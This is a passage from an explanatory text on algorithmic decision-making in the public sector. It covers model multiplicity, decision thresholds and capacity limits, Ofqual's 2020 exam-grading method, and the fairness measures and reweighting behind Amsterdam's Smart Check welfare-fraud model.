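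Cooper and colleagues propose that the combined model should make no prediction about someone when its component models disagree too much. A caseworker could then decide. This is a more honest way to handle the uncertainty, but it takes staff time and depends on the caseworker knowing something the models do not.

Neither method helps people whom every model ranks too low. In the hospital simulations, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients did not appear on any list, depending on how the researchers generated the models. The models had learned from the same records, so they tended to rank the same people too low.

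Jain and colleagues argue that comparing near-equal models shows only a small part of the freedom an agency has when places are limited. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 who all qualify, and each serves the same number of qualified people. In the hospital data, two lists drawn at random from all those with the same number of qualified patients would agree about roughly 75% of people, compared with about 95% for the models' lists. But the 75% is calculated in hindsight. A hospital can't draw from all the equally good lists, because it doesn't yet know who will turn out to qualify. The comparison therefore suggests that the hospital needs more information about patients, and is weaker evidence that it could have found these lists by training more models.

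Decision-makers can acknowledge the uncertainty openly by using a lottery. Creel and Hellman suggest picking a model at random from the near-equal ones, so that someone rejected by one employer's model has a better chance with the next employer. This would help at a single public agency only if the agency drew a new model from time to time. Even then, most people would get the same result as before if the models agreed as closely as those in the hospital study.

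Jain and colleagues also tested a lottery that needs only one model. The patients with the highest scores get the first three-quarters of the places. The hospital then draws lots for the remaining quarter among the next patients on the list, with two candidates for each place and chances weighted by their scores. When 250 of 1,000 patients got a place and 320 qualified, the lottery selected about 217 qualified patients, compared with about 219 for the near-equal neural networks. With 500 places and 550 qualified patients, it selected about 443 instead of 452. The drop in qualified patients selected is small, though not always zero. Some people just below the cut-off gain a real chance, but patients further down the list still have none.

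### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An agency can also use its choice among equally accurate models to reduce gaps between groups. In the German study, penalised regression and the random forest were almost equally accurate under the 25% rule: 29.0% of the spells selected by penalised regression lasted over a year, compared with 28.9% for the random forest. But the nationality gap was 9 points for penalised regression and 13 for the random forest. An agency that wanted to narrow this gap could have chosen penalised regression without losing accuracy.

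United States law gives some organisations a reason to look for such alternatives. Dai and colleagues explain that in credit, housing and employment, a company can defend a system that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the system is a business necessity. The company can still be liable if the person suing it finds an alternative that meets the same need and discriminates less. Some legal scholars want to require companies to search for such models themselves, because multiplicity makes it likely that one exists.

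Dai and colleagues find that a deliberate search can achieve much more than luck, because a model picked at random from those of nearly equal accuracy is typically much less fair than the fairest of them. But they count every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers as a model, which gives 1,024 models for ten people. Ordinary training could not produce some of these, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what a search could gain than to a forecast for a particular agency.

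According to Dai and colleagues, Laufer and colleagues showed that finding the fairest near-equal model is NP-hard in general, so no known method is always fast for large problems. Dai and colleagues found fast methods for two measures of fairness, under certain conditions. Laufer and colleagues also show that there are limits to how fair a near-equal model can be, and that a model that is fairer for the people in the test data may not be fairer for the people an agency scores later.

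In the German study, the ranking of models by fairness changed with the training years. When the researchers trained the models on data from 2010 to 2015, penalised regression had a smaller nationality gap than gradient boosting under the 25% rule, 9 points against 12. When they used data from 2015 alone, penalised regression had the larger gap, 10 points against 8. An agency that searches for a fairer model should therefore test its choice on people whose data were not used in the search, and test it again once the model is in use.

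A search may also find only modest improvements, because the models share the same data. Jain and colleagues compared the number of chronic illnesses among the Black and white patients on each hospital list. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients had more chronic illnesses, which suggests that they had to be sicker to get a place. The lowest ratio on any model's list was about 1.2. A list with equally many qualified patients could have lowered it to about 0.9, but again only with hindsight.

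### Keeping advice valid when the model changes

Multiplicity also affects people who have already been rejected. A lender may tell a rejected applicant to raise her credit score by 50 points. By the time she has done so, the lender may have replaced its model with an equally accurate one that rejects her again. One solution is to give only advice that would work under almost any replacement model. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) shows that such advice tends to push everyone towards the behaviour of the majority and places an extra burden on underrepresented groups.

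Ganesh and colleagues propose that the organisation share the burden of keeping its advice valid. When it replaces its model, it can choose, from candidates that are about equally accurate, one under which the advice it has already given still holds. They tested this on 39 data sets. They gave advice based on one model, assumed that people followed it, and then trained a set of possible replacements on new cases. Choosing the replacement carefully helped to keep advice valid without making it so demanding. The same approach could work for a job centre that tells people how to qualify for a course, but the centre might face a trade-off, because the replacement that keeps the most advice valid may not have the smallest gap between groups.

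## Setting the threshold for action

Once an agency has picked a model, it has to decide how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. It can weigh the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of missing a case, or it can work out how many cases its staff and budget can handle and take that many, starting with the highest scores.

### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the probability that an application to the invented housing-benefit office contains an error. If the office checks the application, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the check is needless, at a cost of C_FP (for "false positive"). If it lets the application through, there is a probability of *p* that it misses an error, at a cost of C_FN ("false negative"). Checking has the lower expected cost when

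(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the office should check when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so the office doesn't need to value either in euros, but it does have to compare an overpayment with an honest applicant's delayed rent.

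The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If every check also uses staff time worth 0.5, whether or not it finds anything, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.2 to (1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.3.

### The cost ratio behind a threshold

By the same rule, an agency that acts above a threshold *t* behaves as if a missed case were (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a wrong action, even if nobody there has compared the two errors. A threshold of 0.1 implies a ratio of 9, and a threshold of 0.8 implies a ratio of one quarter. Much statistical software uses 0.5 unless the analyst changes it, and an analyst who keeps that default treats the two errors as equally bad. The threshold of 0.56 in Amsterdam's welfare check would imply that missing a case was slightly less bad than investigating someone needlessly.

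This reasoning holds only if the scores are true probabilities, so that one in five people who score 0.2 are true cases. Allegheny County's cut-offs of 12 and 18 are positions in a ranking and imply no cost ratio by themselves. Even scores between 0 and 1 can differ from the real probabilities. Rule-breakers made up about half of Rotterdam's training data, but only about 21% of recipients picked at random. If the data had been representative in every other way, a score of 0.5 would have meant a real probability of about 0.21. A threshold of 0.5 would then seem to weigh the two errors equally, but would imply that a missed case is nearly four times as bad as a needless investigation.

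A high AUC doesn't protect against this, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. To find out what its scores mean, an agency has to group past cases by score and count how many in each group were true, preferably using cases it picked at random.

### When capacity sets the threshold

The housing office has staff for 200 checks per 1,000 applications, so its threshold is the score of the 200th application on the list. That score changes from month to month. If errors become more common, the 200th application will be riskier than before, and the office will let through applications it would have checked earlier in the year.

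An office with limited capacity still has to weigh missed errors against needless checks. If the 200th application has a 20% chance of containing an error and the office thinks it worth checking, it must think a missed error is at least four times as bad as a needless check. It may think the ratio is higher and want to do more checks than its staff can handle. Whoever sets the staffing budget therefore decides how many errors the office will miss, perhaps without knowing it.

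Cutting capacity can also widen the gaps between groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose 200 people in a town need help, 100 from the north and 100 from the south. The town sorts them into three bands by need. The top band has 45 northerners and 5 southerners, the middle band 35 and 15, and the bottom band 20 and 80. The town helps the top band first and draws lots within a band if it cannot help everyone in it.

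| Places | Northerners helped | Southerners helped | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1.5 |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 4 |
| 50 | 45% | 5% | 40 points | 9 |

When the town cuts the number of places from 100 to 50, the difference in percentage points shrinks but the ratio more than doubles. The town could instead give each band a fixed share of the places. The ratio would then stay constant as places became scarcer, as long as no band had more places than people. But some people in the bottom band would get help while some in the top band went without.

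### More places or better predictions?

An agency that misses too many people can improve its model or expand its capacity to act on more cases. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options for programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. It measures success by the share of those people who are on the agency's list. The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equally small increase in *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. If the ratio is 3, the agency should be willing to pay up to three times as much for a point of capacity as for a point of *R*².

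The test used 553,980 spells of unemployment in Germany that began between 2010 and 2015. A model trained on spells from 2010 and 2011 predicted how many days each spell from 2015 would last, up to two years. The model explained 15% of the variation in length, which is typical of such systems.

The list included 28% of the unemployment spells that lasted over a year when it had places for 10% of job seekers, and 56% when it had places for 25%. Better modelling made much less difference in the earlier German comparison, where switching from penalised regression to gradient boosting raised this share by less than two percentage points. But because the predictions are weak, the employment service would have to screen about 40% of job seekers to reach three-quarters of the spells that lasted over a year, which were about 15% of all spells.

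In general, extra capacity helps more when the agency can reach only a small part of the group it is looking for, or when its model is moderately good, as most are. Better prediction helps more when the agency selects people almost at random and already has a reasonable number of places, or when the model is nearly perfect and there are about as many places as people in need. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a decision tree small enough to fit on a sheet of paper. The share of people found fell by 1% to 8%, which an employment service could make up for by screening somewhat more people.

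These results depend on treating false alarms as harmless. In the cost rule, that means setting C_FP to zero, which lowers the threshold to zero and leaves capacity as the only limit on how many people the agency acts on. This assumption is reasonable for job counselling that people can turn down, but would be a poor one for a fraud investigation. If 150 of every 1,000 job seekers are long-term cases, going from 100 places to 250 doubles the number of these cases found, from about 42 to 84, but nearly triples false alarms, from about 58 to 166.

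### Eleven ways to replace an exam

In 2020 a capacity limit helped decide the exam grades of most pupils in England. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. These included GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and universities use to select students. The government directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the regulator did this.

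Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have received, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Teachers gave 37.7% of A-level entries an A or A*, compared with 25.2% in the 2019 exams. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual expected the rankings to be more reliable than the grades, so it looked for a statistical method to set how many of each grade a school should get, and used the teachers' rankings to decide which pupils got them.

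Ofqual compared 11 methods. Five predicted pupils' marks from their earlier exam results, three predicted grades in a similar way, and three started from the school's own past results in the subject. Ofqual tested each method by predicting the 2019 grades from earlier data and counting how often the prediction was exactly right. The three methods based on schools' past results did well throughout, though at least one of the others came close. Practical considerations also affected the choice, because four exam boards had to apply the method to up to 157 qualifications at once and some of the more complex models failed to produce a result.

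The test made every method look more accurate than it would be in use. No teachers had ranked the pupils of 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. In earlier research, teachers' estimates had a correlation of between 0.76 and 0.85 with actual grades, which is good but well short of perfect. Even with the true rankings, Ofqual's main claim for A levels was that over 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants. An error of one grade can make a pupil miss a university offer.

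### How a school's past set its grades

For each grade, the chosen method calculated the share of a school's pupils who should get that grade or a higher one:

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share who achieved it at the school in recent years (three for A levels). The terms *q* and *p* are the shares expected among this year's pupils and the earlier pupils, given their results at a younger age and the national pattern. The difference between them raises the school's quota if this year's group is stronger and lowers it if the group is weaker. The term *r* reduces this adjustment when some pupils' results from a younger age are missing.

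Ofqual works through an example with 35 pupils. In the past, 42.7% of the school's pupils got a B or better. The national pattern predicts 43.7% for this year's group and 38.3% for the earlier ones, and *r* is 0.89. The new share is 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5%, so the top 17 pupils get at least a B. The same calculation for the lowest grade gives 3.1% of the class a fail, so the pupil ranked 35th fails, whatever grade the teacher submitted. Finally, the exam boards moved some pupils near the boundaries up or down a grade to bring the national totals into line.

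Emails published by Schools Week (2021) include the objection that pupils would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit", and that improving schools would lose out. Ofqual had considered projecting schools' trends forward, but found that very few schools improve steadily. In one analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools beat the average national change two years running. That is a good reason not to extrapolate, but it did not help an exceptional pupil at a school whose pupils had rarely earned top grades.

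### When the teacher's grade counted

A school's past results say little about a class of three. Ofqual therefore gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes, using the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year (*n*) and the total in the earlier years (*m*):

*H* = 2 / (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

If *H* was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, only the statistical method counted. In between, Ofqual blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − *H*) / 10. For an A-level class that is the same size every year, *m* is 3*n* and *H* is 1.5*n*. Teachers' grades therefore counted fully in such classes with up to three pupils, partly in those with four to nine, and not at all in those with ten or more.

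Suppose Leila's teachers give two-thirds of her class a B or better, and she is the lowest-ranked of these pupils. The statistical method allows only half the class a B or better. Before any national adjustment, her grade depends on the size of the class:

| Pupils each year | *H* | Weight on teachers' grades | Pupils who get B or better | Leila's rank | Leila's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 100% | 2 | 2nd | B |
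| 6 | 9 | 60% | 4 | 4th | B |
| 9 | 13.5 | 15% | 5 | 6th | C |
| 30 | 45 | 0% | 15 | 20th | C |

Ofqual could have chosen limits other than 5 and 15. It also simulated limits of 1 and 10 and of 10 and 20, assuming that teachers graded generously. The share of A-level grades at A or above would have exceeded the statistical prediction by 0.43 percentage points with limits of 1 and 10, 0.89 with 5 and 15, and 1.51 with 10 and 20. Based on the 2019 entries, lowering the upper limit from 15 to 10 would have removed teachers' influence on the number of each grade for another 8.5% of A-level entries.

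Ofqual could have cancelled out the generosity to small classes by marking down everyone else. It decided not to, because pupils in large classes would then have received lower grades than their school's record supported.

### Who lost grades, and the reversal

Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August 2020. The process had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all entries fell by two or more.

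| Type of school or college | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 points |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 points |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 points |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 points |
| Sixth-form or further-education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 points |

The rule for small classes probably explains much of the difference between independent schools and colleges, though their intake may also have changed. Comparing subjects makes the rule's effect clear. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough for teachers' grades to count fully, and the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 points higher than the statistical prediction. In mathematics, the figures were 9% and 0.4 points. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any group of pupils, but a rule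 that applies to all types of school can still favour those where small classes are common.

Within days, the authorities stopped treating the calculated grades as final. Pupils received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

### Was comparability a good enough reason?

Before the results, Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) assured schools that the grades would "carry the same currency" as those of other years. This comparability mattered because pupils from 2019 and 2021 would compete with those of 2020 for university places and jobs. Teachers' grades were also not comparable with each other, so accepting them all would penalise pupils whose teachers had been cautious.

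Comparability describes the whole distribution of grades, so a regulator can award the right number of As nationally and still give many of them to the wrong pupils. The method also did not fully achieve comparability. Deliberate leniency, including towards small classes, raised the national share of grades at A or above by 2.4 percentage points, and pupils who had benefited competed for the same university places as pupils in large classes who had not.

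Ofqual also had its own reason to be more generous, since it wrote that giving many pupils grades that were too low would be far more serious than giving grades that were too high. If a grade that is too low is twice as bad as one that is too high, the cost rule is to award the higher grade whenever the pupil has more than a one-in-three chance of deserving it. Following that rule for everyone would have raised the national results, which the government had told Ofqual to avoid as far as possible. Because the quotas put the government's aim first, Ofqual could be lenient only at the margins.

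The reversal gave priority to avoiding grades that were too low. It also gave up comparability with earlier years, since at least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or above. Differences in how generously teachers graded remained. If a cautious teacher had submitted a C and the calculated grade was also a C, the pupil kept the C, while an equally good pupil with a more optimistic teacher got a B.

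## Choosing a measure of fairness: Amsterdam's welfare check

Ofqual checked its grades for bias against groups of pupils and found no evidence of it. Before running such a check, an agency has to decide what counts as bias, and the same model can pass one reasonable test and fail another. Amsterdam faced this decision when it built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications to investigate. The city tried harder than most to make its model fair, and it let journalists run their own tests on the results.

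### How the city built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The applicant may wait longer for the money as a result. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

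The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each one contributed to a score. Smart Check used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

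The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted this label was open to interpretation. Two staff members could label a case differently based on the same unexplained bank transfer.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

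### Four measures of the same model

Analysts can compare a model's flags between groups in several ways. *Statistical parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whether or not the flags are right. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. In the earlier example of 1,000 housing-benefit applications, it was 140 of 200, or 70%. The *false positive share* is the share of everyone in the group whom the model flagged wrongly, which was 140 of 1,000, or 14%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with correct applications whom the model flagged, which was 140 of 900, or 15.6%.

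Lighthouse Reports calculated all four for the city's first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged (statistical parity) | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, by different amounts. Their false positive share was 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants, and their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because the model was more often wrong when it flagged them.

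A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to hide could rightly complain that the model was much more likely to flag her than a Dutch applicant in the same position. A Dutch applicant under investigation would also have a valid complaint, because the city was acting on weaker evidence against him than against the non-Dutch applicants it investigated.

Statistical parity is a weak test on its own, since a city could pass it by flagging a random third of each group. But it is the only one of the four measures that does not depend on the labels, an advantage *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) also notes. This is useful when staff disagree about what the label means.

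### Why the city chose the false positive share

The handbook helps analysts pick a measure through a series of questions that the city took from Aequitas, a fairness toolkit. Analysts decide whether they are worried about unequal selection or unequal errors, whether they trust the labels, and whether the agency's action hurts people or helps them. If it hurts them, analysts then choose whose chances of being wrongly acted against to compare. The false positive share covers everyone in a group, the false discovery rate covers the people the agency acts against, and the false positive rate covers the people it should leave alone.

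For Smart Check, the city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share is also practical, because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the applications it did not flag were in order, and it would not normally investigate those applications.

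Data scientists at the City of Amsterdam who built a model to prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals used the same questions but chose a different measure, the false positive rate. They reasoned that an investigation burdens a citizen and should happen only when necessary, which is close to the concern behind the choice for Smart Check. They considered a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 acceptable when comparing two groups.

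The two measures conflict when groups have different base rates. A group with more applications that merit investigation has fewer that don't, so the same number of wrong flags affects a larger share of them. The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not merit investigation. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would meet the city's standard for Smart Check perfectly. But among applicants who did not merit investigation, it would flag 28% of the Dutch and 37% of the non-Dutch. That ratio of about 1.3 would fail the holiday-rental team's test.

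*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a reason to prefer the false positive rate. If a high score brings a heavier penalty, the difference in average penalty between innocent people in two groups is the increase in penalty times the gap in false positive rates. For example, suppose each investigation delayed a payment by two weeks. Among applicants with nothing for investigators to find, the first model's gap of 18 percentage points would make non-Dutch applicants wait 2.5 days longer on average than Dutch applicants.

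An agency that wants honest people to face the same risk of investigation whatever their background should therefore equalise the false positive rate. The false positive share suits an agency that wants every community to have the same number of needless investigations per head. The choice is subjective because the agency would still have to make it even if it knew every applicant's true situation.

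### What the arithmetic rules out

Suppose a group has *N* people and a base rate of *p*. The model correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* of them and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N*, where TPR is the true positive rate. Dividing wrong flags by correct ones gives FDR / (1 − FDR), so

FDR / (1 − FDR) = [FPR × (1 − *p*)] / [TPR × *p*]

and therefore

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

Chouldechova states the same relation in slightly different terms. Checking it against Amsterdam's figures first requires *p* and the true positive rate. The false positive share equals FPR × (1 − *p*), so for Dutch applicants 1 − *p* is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53.0%, and *p* is 47.0%. The model correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88% of all Dutch applicants. The true positive rate is therefore 20.88 / 47.0, or 44.4%.

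| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate *p* | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| *p* / (1 − *p*) | 0.888 | 1.482 |
| FDR / (1 − FDR) | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| Product of the last three rows | 25.8% | 43.9% |

The products match the published false positive rates of 25.86% and 43.88%, apart from rounding. The figures are therefore consistent with each other, but this is not an independent test, because *p* and the true positive rate come from them.

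The formula implies that if two groups have different base rates, and the model makes both right and wrong flags in each group, then the false discovery rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups, though any two of them can be. If the false discovery and true positive rates were equal, for instance, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have to be 1.482 / 0.888 = 1.67 times the Dutch rate, close to the actual ratio of 1.70.

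Chouldechova used this result to explain the dispute over COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally accurate high-risk ratings had to make some kind of error more often for one group than the other.

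Lighthouse Reports goes further and argues that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The formula does not imply this. Suppose the city had a model that flagged 300 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, 100 of them wrongly, while the base rates stayed the same:

| | First model: Dutch | First model: non-Dutch | Invented model: Dutch | Invented model: non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
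| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 18.9% | 24.8% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 42.5% | 33.5% |

The invented model has a smaller gap than the first model in every row, and no gap in three of them. But it misses many more of the non-Dutch applications that merit investigation, which the city might not accept, and the city's data may not have allowed such a model. Even so, an agency that finds a gap on one measure cannot assume that every remedy will widen the gap on another, so it has to test the models it could use.

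### Reweighting the past cases

The team behind Smart Check knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias against migrants. They used *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. The standard version works like this, using invented numbers:

1. Analysts sort the training cases by nationality and label. Suppose 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases have the label "investigation worthy".
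2. They work out how many cases each combination would have if nationality and label were unrelated. Half of all 200 cases are investigation worthy, so each nationality group would have 50 with that label and 50 without it.
3. They divide the expected number by the actual number to get a weight. Western cases that were investigation worthy get 50 / 40 = 1.25, and non-Western ones get 50 / 60 = 0.83. For cases that were not investigation worthy, the weights are the other way round.
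4. They retrain the model, which now loses more from a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 than on one with a weight of 0.83.

In the weighted data, half of each group is investigation worthy. This makes the model less likely to give high scores for characteristics only because they are more common among non-Western applicants. Nationality helps to set the weights but is still not a variable in the model, so the city does not need it to score a new application.

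Amsterdam changed the weights in these directions, and the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct other biases, and men were still more likely than women to be investigated needlessly.

The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially after the reweighting. The rate was already higher for Dutch applicants, and flagging more of them usually brings in weaker cases, while flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants leaves mostly the stronger ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people before the reweighting, and that this gap widened. A city spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants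 had children.

### The pilot

The city listed Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, under the translated title *Researchworthiness*, and piloted it despite objections from a council that represented welfare recipients. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, and that the applications it flagged were about as likely to merit one as those flagged by caseworkers.

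The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. According to its summary of the final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. According to the journalists' article, one did, but according to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, any comparison with the old method used applications from a different period.

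Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that the city had avoided this uncomfortable fact.

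### A threshold set on the wrong population

The threshold was probably one reason for the extra investigations. More than 50% of the training cases were worth investigating, because they came from people the city had already chosen to investigate. In normal practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. A model trained on the first population will give scores too high for the second, as in Rotterdam.

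The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule, if only the base rate differed. In that case, applications that merited investigation looked the same in both populations, as did those that didn't, and only the mix changed. The real odds that an application merits investigation are then

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

where *s* is the score, *p*₀ the base rate in the training data and *p*₁ the base rate in practice. If *p*₀ is 50%, the last term is 1. A score of 0.56 has odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27, and a base rate of 7% has odds of 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075. Multiplying them gives 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.

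By the cost rule, a city that investigates at a probability of 9% treats a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. Amsterdam would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 to investigate only when the real probability reached 56%.

The effect on the workload could be large. If 70 of 1,000 applications merited investigation, the model, with its original error rates for Dutch applicants, would correctly flag 31 and wrongly flag about 240. That is nearly four times the 70 flags that caseworkers would normally make, and only 11% of the model's flags would be right.

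This example probably exaggerates what happened in the pilot, where flagged applications were about as likely to merit investigation as those picked by caseworkers. The 7% is also only a rough estimate of the true base rate, because caseworkers flag some applications needlessly and miss others. But the pilot's errors also suggest that the city set the threshold too low, as Lighthouse Reports concluded. The pilot had many more false positives for each false negative than earlier tests did.

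### What the base rate leaves unexplained

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the lower base rate does not explain why the bias reversed. On its own, the lower base rate should have brought back the old bias against non-Dutch applicants. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group in the earlier tests, its false positive rates were 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. With a base rate of 7% in both groups and nothing else changed, it would have wrongly flagged 26% of all Dutch applicants and 35% of all non-Dutch ones.

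Chance may account for some of the reversal, because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% higher rate among women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men, and a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the model treated women and men equally. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from earlier applicants in ways unrelated to the base rate.

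The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' errors had. This could be a coincidence, or part of the pattern may come from how investigators judge the cases they receive, regardless of how those cases were selected.

All the measures except statistical parity depend on the investigators' judgements being correct. If the investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between the base rates of 47% and 60% is not real, and some of the model's flags that were counted as correct were mistakes. The handbook advises analysts who do not trust their labels to try other approaches, such as asking whether a decision would change if only the person's age or origin were different. It also assumes that the labels in most data sets can be trusted, which is optimistic here because the city itself considered the label open to interpretation.

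The journalists could not examine individual cases because data protection law prevented the city from sharing them. Instead, officials ran the journalists' code on the real data and returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the results for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain. Because the totals cover one characteristic at a time, they can show how the model treated women or people without Dutch citizenship, but not how it treated women without Dutch citizenship. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against such combined groups in place.

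## Measuring the combined effect of many choices

When Amsterdam reweighted its past cases, it closed the gap on one measure of fairness and widened the gap on another. A change at one stage of building a model can also alter the effect of choices at other stages, so an analyst who varies one choice at a time may miss their combined effect. A *multiverse analysis* varies all the choices at once. The invented benefits office, for instance, could build all 144 systems it might have chosen and compare which applicants each one flags.

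### Running every combination

The procedure has five steps:

1. Analysts list the choices they face, including those they usually settle by habit.
2. For each choice, they list the plausible options.
3. They combine the options in every possible way, leaving out combinations that contradict themselves.
4. They run each combination and record the result.
5. They work out which choices account for the differences between the results.

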